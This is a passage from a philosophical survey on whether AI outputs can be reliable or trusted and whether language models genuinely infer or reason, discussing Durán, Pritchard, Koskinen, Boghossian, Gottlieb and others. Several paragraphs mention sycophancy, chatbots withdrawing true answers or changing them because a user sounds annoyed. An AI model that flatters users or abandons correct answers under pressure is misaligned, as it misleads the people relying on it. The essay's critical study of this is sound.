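- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.**
- **Expert knowledge.**

They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation much stronger, but don't offer a way to measure the difference.

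One of their examples of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represents individual Italians and their contacts, while the other represents whole populations and the travel between them. If both predict the same peak, the prediction is less likely to come from a quirk of either. But the modellers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would affect both.

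Each source of reasons must itself be reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers can't be trusted if the program supplying them produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

Neural networks fit the list less well than simulations do. A network's weights can't be verified against an equation for "this picture shows a melanoma", because there isn't one, so more depends on validation and past use. Perhaps for this reason, the later version of the list in Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) has broader headings: technical performance, the use of established science, and whether a result survives debate and testing by other people. For example, after an AI company's system proposed baricitinib for Covid-19, other researchers reported that the drug might cause herpes infections in some patients, and the company's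 team then advised caution for those patients.

The broader headings matter because a high test score can be misleading. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that supposedly recognises criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of 95%. They are willing to call it reliable, though they hold that a judge who used it would violate people's rights. In *Beyond transparency*, however, Durán (2025) says that a program that labels suspects as criminals is unreliable by the standards of computational reliabilism. This seems the better verdict. If the convicts' photographs came from the police and the others from company websites, a network could score 95% by telling the two sources apart. The score is also suspect because no science connects the shape of a mouth with crime.

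Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to their own side. A system that is right about nearly every patient still counts as reliable after it classifies a woman with cancer as healthy, but it is unclear whether her doctors should keep relying on it. Researchers also rarely have all the relevant evidence of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

Software can explain a network's diagnosis by listing the symptoms that seem to have counted for and against it. But as Durán and Pozzi point out, people then need a reason to believe the explanation, and if that reason comes from another program, they need a reason to believe that program too. Explanations are most useful alongside a system's record, as further evidence about when it goes wrong.

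### Who is reading the output, and what depends on it

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that reliability can't belong to the computer alone, since the belief in question is a person's. They describe a robot that helps emergency services explore places that may contain a radioactive bomb. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this to mean the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. The two people form their beliefs from the same output by different processes, and one process may be reliable when the other is not.

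The robot also maps radiation. The map works for solid objects but may miss radiation from a contaminated laboratory. A police officer can form reliable beliefs from the map if they know this, but otherwise they may walk into the laboratory. Testing the software alone would not show that the reliability of these beliefs depends on what the officer knows.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard of reliability should rise with the stakes. They use a well-known example. You go to the bank on Friday to deposit a cheque, see a long queue, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank is open then. If little depends on the cheque, it seems fair to say you know the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, even though your memory is the same in both cases.

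Many philosophers reject this conclusion. They can say that your belief is equally well supported in both cases, and that the stakes affect only whether you should act without checking. On both views, the man with the sore back needs a better record or another check if a mistake could put him in hospital. The views differ over whether to call his unchecked belief unjustified or only too risky to act on.

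Most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using information from developers about the main design choices and the problems they expect. Certifiers would have to test the machine together with trained users. When such a team does better than either member alone, this is usually called *complementarity*, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a further sign of reliability.

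A certificate can also go out of date. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes "update opacity", a problem that arises when developers change a system that people already use. It also argues that computational reliabilism can't yet settle what to do when a user and a machine disagree. Hospitals that know a program's error rate often have no comparable figure for each doctor, so they can't apply the obvious rule of believing whichever is more reliable.

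### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions about medicines and gets 99% of them right. Twenty of the questions come from people with liver disease, and it gets only 60% of those right.

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people with liver disease | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| All others | 980 | 978 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

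A woman with liver disease asks whether she can take acetaminophen, and the system answers yes. Her question belongs to both the 1,000 and the 20. A single case belongs to many classes with different success rates, which philosophers call the reference-class problem.

If she knows she has liver disease and has seen the table, she should use the 60% figure. The overall figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects other people's questions. Eight of the ten mistakes fall on the 2% of questions that include hers. A 60% figure gives her hardly any warrant for believing the answer.

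If she has liver disease and doesn't know it, the 99% figure is the best estimate she has, and nobody could blame her for using it. A reliabilist still has to say whether her belief is justified, and that depends on how one describes the process that produced it. She is believing a system that is right 99% of the time, but she is also believing it about a person with liver disease, and it is right about such people 60% of the time.

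A narrower class is not always better. She is also 71, takes a blood thinner, and asked her question in Portuguese. If we keep adding such details, we end up with a class that contains only her question, and there the system is right either 100% of the time or never. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that a leading statistical method for choosing the class has this problem. Either it gives no definite answer, or it makes reliability the same as truth, so that every true belief counts as reliably formed, even a lucky guess.

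The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible advice, but 20 questions is a small sample. A system whose real success rate with such patients was anywhere between about 36% and 81% could easily have got 12 of them right. The woman can't be sure that the real rate is 60%, but even 81% is far below 99%.

More data would help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that making predictions about many individuals at once mitigates the problem. A developer with a million graded answers could look for weak spots in thousands of groups, including older people with liver disease. That isn't possible with 20 questions, or for a user who sees only the overall score.

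The system's overall accuracy also depends on who is asking. At a clinic where half of the questions come from people with liver disease, the same system that is right 99% of the time in the test will be right only about 80% of the time.

### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard, who argues that generative AI can't be trusted as a person can, also argues that nobody should trust it even as an object. He grants that its answers are accurate with a high probability. His objection is that they are unsafe, meaning that they could easily have been false:

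1. It is appropriate to trust a source of information only if it could not easily be wrong.
2. A person doesn't know something if the belief, formed in the same way, could easily have been false.
3. Generative AI could easily give false answers, even though most of its answers are true.
4. So it isn't trustworthy, and people who believe something only because it said so don't know it.

The first step uses the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails on every jump. Pritchard says that no skydiver should trust it, however good its record, and that skydivers carry a second parachute so that failure isn't a close possibility.

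This example doesn't cleanly separate safety from reliability. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is terrible whatever the reason. Adding a second one of the same quality would cut the chance that both fail to one in 10,000, if they fail independently, so it makes the skydiver's equipment more reliable as well as safer.

The lottery is a better example. Someone with a national lottery ticket works out the odds and concludes that the ticket has lost. This belief is overwhelmingly likely to be true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because it would be false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, even though misprints may well be more common than winning tickets. Pritchard asks readers to imagine how they would react if an acquaintance tore up their ticket because of the odds. They would be appalled, and would complain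 that the acquaintance didn't know it had lost.

If Pritchard is right, high reliability is not enough for knowledge, but it may still be enough for reasonable belief. It is reasonable, for example, to believe that a lottery ticket will lose and to make no plans for spending the prize. Computational reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, so it is compatible with Pritchard's argument. Someone who wants to avoid a dangerous dose also needs a low chance of error more than knowledge.

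### Could the answers easily have been false?

The third step depends on facts about machines. Pritchard's evidence is that generative AI sometimes makes things up, including sources. He also mentions image systems that describe one picture correctly but get another badly wrong, even though the two look the same to people.

A low error rate alone can't refute him, because the lottery player's belief has a lower one than almost any source of information. The question is whether a small change would have produced a false answer. A tester can easily investigate this with a chatbot by asking the same question again, rewording it, misspelling it or putting it in the middle of a long conversation. If 100 attempts all give the right answer, a small change would probably not have produced a false one, though the real error rate could still be as high as 3%.

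A good chatbot should pass this test on questions like the capital of France, but it may not on an obscure point of law. Pritchard draws a conclusion about generative AI as a whole, but a person forms one belief at a time, and some questions are much easier than others. He could reply that a user who believes whatever the chatbot tells her uses the same method for both questions, but deciding whether she does raises the reference-class problem again.

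Models that can search, cite or abstain also differ from the ones that invented sources. A model that looks up the winning numbers on a newspaper's website benefits from the newspaper's care. It can still pick the wrong page or miscopy a number, but it no longer has to guess. A citation lets the user check the answer, but it doesn't make an unchecked answer safe, because a real page may not support what the model reports.

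Abstaining removes errors only if a model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If the system in the table declined all 20 questions about liver disease, 99.8% of its remaining answers would be right. Real models can fall far short of this. In the dosing test, GPT-5.6-terra was much more likely than GPT-4o-mini to answer that a question left out something essential, but at least three in ten of its approvals were still wrong. Those approvals were not even reliable, so Pritchard's third step is plainly true of them. The test doesn't show how the best systems of 2026 perform when they search and check their sources.

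Pritchard also supports the third step by arguing that invented answers reveal an indifference to truth. When a user objects, the system usually withdraws the false statement at once, which suggests to him that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. But this is weak evidence, because a chatbot that tends to flatter its users may withdraw a true statement just as readily. And whether a belief is safe depends on how easily it could have been false, whatever the reason.

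### Do human experts pass?

Pritchard says experts' errors are different in kind. A confused expert is at least trying to be accurate, and a lying expert knows what the truth is supposed to be. This difference matters for blame, but not obviously for safety. If a tired pharmacist misremembers a limit one time in 50, a customer who gets the right answer could easily have got a wrong one, however hard the pharmacist was trying.

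Many beliefs that people take from experts are probably unsafe. Mathematicians, for example, accepted Kempe's false proof for eleven years. But a pharmacist who looks up the dose, compares it with the patient's record and has a colleague check the label would catch most of her slips. Her answer is safe because of this procedure, and her sincerity helps mainly by making her follow it when nobody is watching.

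The same standard should apply to machines, and Pritchard's view allows this. He denies only that people can gain knowledge by *trusting* generative AI. People who expect invented answers, look for errors and find independent support can come to know things with its help. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide that support. The man with the sore back can read the package leaflet. The chatbot may still have helped him by telling him what to look for, even if he learns the answer from the leaflet, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

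### Who answers for the machine in science?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from Hardwig's point that no member of a large research team can vouch for the whole result. Koskinen thinks most philosophers of the subject accept that scientists manage this by trusting colleagues to follow accepted methods and not to cheat. Peer review and documentation reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, since reviewers must be honest too. Such trust makes sense only towards people who can be held accountable for what they do.

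Trust in scientific instruments used to rest on people who understood them. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust the people who designed it, and they do know. If she relies on an AI system that is essentially opaque, she depends on something that can't take responsibility, and no one behind it understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it.

Researchers designed a small, garishly coloured sticker to fool image classifiers, and Koskinen uses it as an example of what can go wrong. When the sticker appears in a photograph, classifiers label the image a toaster, whatever else it shows. A scientist would notice this mistake but might miss a subtler one. Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes how scientists work. It doesn't solve this problem, however, because it explains when to rely on a system but not whom to trust.

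Peters was an early critic of the view that AI-based science must pose a social epistemological problem (*Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, 2024). In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he argues that trust in such science doesn't require full transparency. Ortmann argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that dependence on AI raises no new problem of this sort, and offers as a counterexample AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its workings are opaque, but biologists reasonably rely on it, since they can compare its predictions with shapes that other scientists have measured in the laboratory.

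A defender of Koskinen could reply that biologists must still trust whoever made the measurements and ran the comparison. That is true, but those people are accountable in the ordinary way and can answer for the test without understanding the network. Medicine has long relied on this kind of accountability. Pharmacologists still debate how acetaminophen relieves pain, but the people who ran the trials can answer for the evidence that it does, and for the dose at which it harms the liver.

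So the chain of trust must include someone who has tested the machine on cases like the present one, but not necessarily someone who understands it. For new kinds of protein or patient, there may be no such tester. Koskinen also worries about value judgements. A classifier that misses few cancers may raise many false alarms, and someone should decide which error is worse. Testers can measure both error rates and choose between systems, but they can't weigh a trade-off they haven't noticed.

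*Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) argues against the assumption that science needs trust. On Machery's definitions, trusting a scientist's report means assuming that the scientist has good reasons for it, while relying on the report means assuming only that the scientist can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this sense. They miss more often than they hit, so he shouldn't assume that any one of them will hit the ball, but he has good grounds for putting them in the team. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next chance.

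Machery quotes a senior scientist whose junior colleague had made up exciting data. She had stopped looking at his original results because she wanted to believe them. Machery says she should carry on with her research and rely on colleagues who show real signs of competence and good intentions, without assuming that they have succeeded. The case also shows that people fabricate results and that a good record can make others stop checking.

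Machery's position is closer to Koskinen's than it sounds. Assuming that colleagues are trying to give good reasons involves assuming something about their honesty, which is much of what Koskinen means by trust. The position is also hard to apply to machines. Machery's article is about people, and it is doubtful that AlphaFold2 tries to do anything. If it doesn't, biologists can't rely on it in Machery's sense, although they plainly rely on it in the ordinary sense.

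Trust in a machine has to rest on evidence of how it performs, since there is no evidence that it is trying. If a colleague is honest, others have some reason to expect her to tell them when she can't solve an unfamiliar problem. A biologist who uses a neural network to study an unusual protein needs a different reason to expect a warning, such as tests showing that the network's confidence scores fall when its predictions get worse.

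## What it takes to draw an inference, and whether language models do (from 2014)

A language model with a good record is more likely to do well on new questions if it reached its past answers by reasoning. Whether it did depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on what counts as drawing an inference. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what counts, even for people.

### The Tortoise who won't draw the conclusion

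The difficulty goes back to a comic dialogue that the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* published in a philosophy journal in 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

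The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles asks it to accept this as a further premise, C, and it agrees once he has written C in his notebook. But it still doesn't accept that Z must be true if A, B and C are, so Achilles has to add that as premise D, and then add E in the same way. Months later, he has nearly filled the notebook. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says there are several million to come.

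The usual lesson drawn from Carroll's puzzle is that a rule of inference is not one more premise. People who only collect premises never reach a conclusion, because reaching one requires doing something with the premises. A simple program that applies modus ponens never gets stuck like Achilles, because its rule isn't among the lines it searches. It copies out whatever follows THEN. So the puzzle is no reason to think that machines can't reach conclusions. The worry is that one line merely triggers another in the machine, which may not be enough for inference, since one thought can trigger another in a person who isn't inferring anything.

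### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?* (2012, in print 2014), the New York University philosopher Paul Boghossian examines what inferring something involves beyond being caused to think it. He gives the example of waking up, remembering that it rained last night, and concluding that the streets are wet. He proposes a "taking condition" on inference, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

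*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, a later article by Boghossian (2018), gives an example of what the condition excludes. Whenever a gloomy man in the style of Woody Allen thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of its content. But he isn't concluding from his own enjoyment that people suffer, and nobody would accuse him of a bad argument.

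Boghossian wants an account of inference to explain why the premises become the thinker's reason for believing the conclusion, why the belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and why other people can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. Responsibility doesn't follow from the reasons being good or bad. Digestion can be good or bad too, but people are only indirectly responsible for theirs.

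He rules out machines in a single sentence, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might blame their designers, builders or users. He also excludes animals. He includes children, partly because adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. People now tell chatbots the same thing, and the chatbots often go back over their answers. This suggests that criticism can correct a process even if nothing in the process deserves it, though criticizing a chatbot in this way isn't the same as blaming it. Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot needs to know whether good reasons support its answer, while the question of who deserves blame matters mostly afterwards.

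The taking condition may lead to the same regress as Carroll's story of the Tortoise. Suppose that taking premises to support a conclusion means believing that they do. Someone who infers that the streets are wet then has an extra belief, which looks just like Carroll's C. If she has to infer her conclusion from the premises and this belief together, she must also take them together to support it, which requires another belief, and so on.

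Boghossian answers two regresses. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she had to infer this, she could never begin, so he says that in basic cases she has a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. The second concerns how the taking leads her to the conclusion. He compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, which guides her shots without her having to reason from it. When people infer quickly, the taking is tacit, like the rules for unlocking a phone that they once learned and now follow while thinking about something else.

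These answers may stop the regress, but the second raises a problem. If a tacit state can lead a thinker to a conclusion without further inference, it works much like the rule in the program that copies out what follows THEN. Boghossian needs to explain why the tacit state is a taking and the program's rule is only a mechanism. His phone example suggests an answer, because people who get stuck try to recall the rule and check whether they followed it. A language model can also state a rule and withdraw it, though the rule it states may not describe what it did, as when a model described carrying the 1.

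Other philosophers would rather give up the taking condition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's article, agrees that appealing to unconscious processes won't help as long as the condition stands, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think people get by inference, without calling it incoherent.

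### Rules built into a mind

Carroll's moral suggests putting the rule in the machinery of thought and not among the thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, build a theory of inference on this idea. On their view, the step from one thought to another is an inference if it meets three conditions:

1. Both thoughts have parts in the way sentences do. "Bananas are often yellow" divides sensibly only at certain points, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still shows part of the scene.
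2. A rule built into the mind's architecture links the two thoughts because of how their parts are arranged.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

For example, a mind might have the rule that if something is an adjective-noun, it is a noun. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will then, all else being equal, also think that Bertha is a cow. The rule applies to any adjective and noun, so it would also lead from "this is a toy gun" to "this is a gun", but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open how good the mind's rules are. The regress never starts, because the person doesn't have to think of the rule, even unconsciously. Their mind only has to work in such a way that a thought of the first form leads to one of the second, unless something like a memory failure or a blow to the head gets in the way.

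They cite an experiment suggesting that people do infer like this without noticing. Participants read a sentence such as "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then showed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to be aware of it, and this still made it easier to think of q. Showing q in the same way did not make it easier to think of p, although the sentence had mentioned both. Associations usually work in both directions, so this looks more like modus ponens than association.

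Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also suggest a way to tell inferences from associations. Suppose a woman discovers that bananas are really red and that pranksters have been fooling her for years. She will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But suppose an experiment has made her think of the sun exploding whenever she thinks of the American president. She can break this habit only by thinking of one without the other many times, not by being told that the two are unrelated.

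### Lions and giraffes

In 2019, the American philosopher Cameron Buckner required even less for inference, because he wanted to include infants and animals that have no language. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells his main example. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. Buckner thinks a lioness makes the simplest kind of inference when she judges that a new case is like the safe ones and attacks, even though she follows no formal rule. He considers inference a refined form of association, not a different kind of process.

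This is probably the easiest account for a neural network to satisfy, since networks are good at sorting cases by learned similarities. But an inference of this kind can still lead to a false conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that an overnight storm covers the ground with sand not quite deep enough to trap a giraffe. The lioness can't see the difference, draws the same conclusion as before, and the giraffe kicks her in the head. Her kind of inference works in a new case only if that case resembles the old ones in the relevant way. Modus ponens, by contrast, works on any subject, even invented things like blicks and daxes. So a user who wonders whether a chatbot's track record extends to an unusual question will learn more from knowing what kind of inference it makes than from knowing whether philosophers agree to call it inference.

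### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

If language models don't think at all, they don't infer in any of these ways. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, offer a short argument for this conclusion:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

They call a thinker "rational" if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct when the starting beliefs entail or support the final belief.

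The first premise allows for plenty of mistakes, and they offer it only as true by and large. They ask us to imagine a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They think it would be better to say that this individual isn't a thinker than that it thinks and always gets things wrong.

The second premise depends on what a language model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that, because a language model is trained on text, its starting beliefs would always be about patterns of words. It might believe, for instance, that "Neil Armstrong" usually comes after "the first person to walk on the Moon was". This is a belief about English, and a model that moved from it to a belief about the Moon would be confusing words with things.

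Perhaps the model's conclusions are about words too. Stoljar and Zhang think this would hardly help, since its correct inferences would still be only about words. But by their definition the model would then be rational, so the second premise would be false. They would have shown at most that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world.

Facts about words can also be evidence about the world. People write that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon because he was, and a historian of the Moon landing relies almost entirely on what people wrote and recorded. She can say why she considers such records reliable. A model would need some equivalent of this, but inferences that start from text aren't necessarily bad.

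Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. For example, a maths teacher who marks a pupil's step wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. This holds on all three accounts of inference, because people can take weak premises to support a conclusion, a mind could have a bad rule built into it, and the lioness can misjudge the sand. A machine that infers badly is therefore still thinking, since inferring is a kind of thinking.

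This works against anyone who cites a model's mistakes as proof that it doesn't think, but it is less convincing about Stoljar and Zhang's extreme case. The pupil's wrong step counts as an inference partly because many of her other steps make sense. If nothing she wrote ever followed from anything else, her teacher might well doubt that she was doing mathematics. But current models' arguments mostly make sense, so the case against them has to depend on the second premise.

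### Do they only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a bad reasoner still thinks, but that language models probably don't reason at all, even badly. In their view, if models think, they do so only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They assume that models have mental states about the world, which they admit is controversial.

Their test develops the one Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed. If only conditioning, and not giving reasons, can directly change the step from one thought to another, the step is probably an association. Someone who eats lutefisk (a Scandinavian fish dish) and vomits will feel sick when she next smells it. Telling her that somebody had poisoned that fish won't cure her, but two kinds of conditioning might. In extinction, one thing keeps appearing without the other, as when a dog hears a bell so often without getting food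 that it stops salivating. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does:

| Method | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" stops putting "furiously" after "sleep" once it has trained on Wikipedia | Extinction |
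| Fine-tuning on people's ratings | Low scores stop a model telling users that their questions are stupid | Counterconditioning |
| Changing the settings | A higher "temperature" makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often | Not a direct change to any one step; more like putting electrodes in a brain |
| Conversation | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas, so it can't be the capital | Not a response to reasons |

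The last verdict is the surprising one. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9, and it does this with no further training. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning, and not much like association. They still deny that it is a response to reasons:

1. To change a conclusion for a reason, a thinker has to believe the reason.
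2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
3. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. So the model can't come to believe anything a user tells it, and can't change its conclusions for that reason.

The second step is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as lasting beliefs. A passing judgement could consist in the numbers a network computes from the conversation, with no change to its weights. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds, but forget it within ten minutes and would make the same mistake again. It would be strange to deny that they responded to the argument. A model that repeats its mistake in the next conversation is in a similar position.

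We should also expect fixed weights if a model has rules built into its architecture. When the woman learns that bananas are red, she applies the same rules of inference to a new premise and reaches a new conclusion. Likewise, if something in a model's weights functions as modus ponens, a conversation should supply premises without changing the weights.

A separate question is whether anything in the weights does this. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that such networks don't use variables, like the X in a rule that applies to any X, and have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically. This is evidence against built-in rules in the models of the time, but newer models may differ.

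Their verdicts on training are open to a similar reply. Schools also reward right answers and mark down wrong ones, and some pupils learn to reason as a result. So a habit that rewards can produce or remove may still be sensitive to reasons.

### Responding to the reason or to the wording

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, note that some models withdraw a conclusion when a user points out a problem with it, and also when they review their own written steps. This looks like the kind of change that Gottlieb and colleagues think conversation can't produce.

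But a chatbot might also back down because the user sounds annoyed. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) discuss this tendency to go along with users' beliefs, known as sycophancy, in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* To find out what made a model change its answer, we have to vary the user's reason and wording separately.

Suppose the man with the sore back mentions that he has just taken a cold remedy, and the chatbot approves a full dose of acetaminophen without asking what was in it. He could then add any of the following:

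| What he adds | If it responds to the reason | If it responds to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The cold remedy also contains acetaminophen | withdraws its approval | withdraws its approval |
| The same fact in Portuguese, with "paracetamol" for "acetaminophen" | withdraws its approval | may not withdraw it |
| The cold remedy also contains menthol | does not withdraw it on that account | may withdraw it |
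| He is sure that the answer is wrong, but gives no reason | may check again, but has no new reason to withdraw it | may withdraw it |

A tester has to look at the whole pattern of answers, because the first message alone fits both explanations. If the chatbot is responding to the reason, its related answers should change too. If it withdraws its approval because the man has already had some acetaminophen, it should count that dose when he asks what he can take at bedtime.

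The wording is always part of the cause, for people as well as machines, since nobody can respond to a pharmacist's reasons without hearing or reading her words. It matters whether the response changes when the meaning changes and stays the same when only the words do. Someone persuaded by the Chinese room argument will answer that a machine could pass all these tests without understanding anything, and no test of this kind can settle that dispute.

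Gottlieb and colleagues could say that even a model that passed every test had merely received new input. But then no system with fixed weights could count as responding to reasons in conversation, whatever it did. Their conclusion would rest on their view of where beliefs must be stored, not on observations of how models change their answers.

### Only statistics?

Statisticians use "inference" for the step from a sample to a generalisation. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that what people call reasoning in language models is only this kind of inference under uncertainty. A model is a fixed function from a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. This makes text generation a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, here the text the model can take in at once. Training fits the probabilities to those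 in the data, and nothing in this objective requires the model's output to be logical. Højer thinks that when the output is logical, it is because the training text was.

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model approximates logic. Suppose the right answer about a dose is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 95% on one wording of the question and 80% on another that means the same. If "yes" gets the rest, the first measure is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is 15 percentage points. The second is how far the correct conclusion falls short of certainty, which is 20 points in the worse case. An ideal reasoner would score zero on both. (So would a model that always answered "no", if the correct answer to every question was "no", so testers also need questions where it is "yes".)

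In Højer's view, good scores would show only that the function is stable, not that the model reasons. But describing a model as a Markov chain leaves out how it gets its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has about 470,000 digits. No machine could store a separate probability for each, so the model has to calculate them. The description doesn't rule out that it does this by following rules, since a program that applies modus ponens to short lines of text is also a fixed function from one text to the next.

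Højer also stresses that nothing guarantees a model's consistency, but the same is true of people. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes shouldn't affect a rational decision, yet they are famous for showing that rewording a choice changes what people choose. The claim about training is also less true of models that developers reward for proofs that pass a checker, since this favours logic without guaranteeing it.

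### Only the appearance of an explanation?

A woman comes home to find her laptop missing and footprints by the window. She considers whether a friend borrowed it or a burglar took it, and accepts the explanation that best fits the evidence. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they reproduce patterns from people's writing, which is full of such explanations.

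Floridi and colleagues imagine a user asking why a car might not start on a cold morning. The reply suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then picks the battery as the most likely cause based on the user's description. But the user has described only the cold. A mechanic who talked like this would be bluffing, and the mention of a description does look like a habit copied from other people's answers. But Floridi and colleagues made up the reply, so it illustrates their view but isn't evidence for it.

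They also distinguish proposing explanations from checking them, and say that models only propose them. Models that can search the web or run programs can do some checking, but Floridi and colleagues reply that this proves their point, because the checking requires extra equipment. Suppose a model identifies a possible fault in a program, runs a test, and drops that diagnosis when the result goes against it. If the result changed the model's answer as a reason should, it is hard to see why needing a tool counts against the model, since mechanics need tools too.

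Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models beat people at some reasoning tasks. They reply that a student who has seen many worked examples can solve a new problem in the same format but may fail if the format changes. This plausibly explains success in exams, but it does not explain well how models have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, because there was no worked solution to copy. The models may have recombined known methods, as mathematicians also do.

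Kempt and Lavie draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They accept that models learn to reason by imitating people's written steps, that they have no direct experience of the world, and that they make odd mistakes as a result. But they think a model that tests and improves its steps is doing a kind of reasoning, even if it is simulating the human kind. On their view, reasoning is more like addition, where a simulation still produces a real sum, than like a storm, where a simulation produces no rain. This is most plausible if the model's answer depends on the steps it has written. Otherwise, the steps are like the working a pupil adds after copying the answer. Only experiments can show whether the answer depends on the steps.

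For a current language model, the accounts give different verdicts, and most of them depend on a disputed assumption:

| Account of inference | Would a current model satisfy it? | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition, with responsibility | No | Nobody can hold a model responsible for its reasoning |
| Taking condition, without responsibility | Perhaps | A tacit state that guides the next step counts as taking |
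| Rules built into the architecture | Perhaps | Its internal states have parts like those of a sentence, and their arrangement causes the next step |
| Flexible categorisation | Probably | Its internal states represent things in the world |
| Steps that reasons can change | Yes, where it passes tests like those with the cold remedy | A judgement that lasts for one conversation is enough |
| The same, with lasting beliefs required | No | Conversation leaves the weights unchanged, and beliefs must be in the weights |
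| Inference to the best explanation | Sometimes | Checking a hypothesis with tools counts, and the result changes the answer |
| Statistical inference | Yes | Generalising from training data is enough |

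## The reasoning a model writes down, and what readers make of it (from 2022)

When people give reasons for what they say, others can check those reasons. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two painkillers are safe together because they share no ingredient, the customer can compare the ingredients on the packets. Language models began to produce something similar in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that models solve multi-step problems much better if they write out the steps first. Developers have since trained models to do this at length.

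A model's written reasoning can help a reader by being faithful or by being sound. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion, whatever produced the answer. Either property can occur without the other, as happens with people's reasons too. A mathematician who guesses a theorem from a picture and proves it a month later publishes a sound argument, but it doesn't describe how she came to believe the theorem. A juror who admits that he voted guilty because he disliked the defendant's face gives a faithful account of his reason, though it doesn't support the verdict.

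### Comparing the text with the computation

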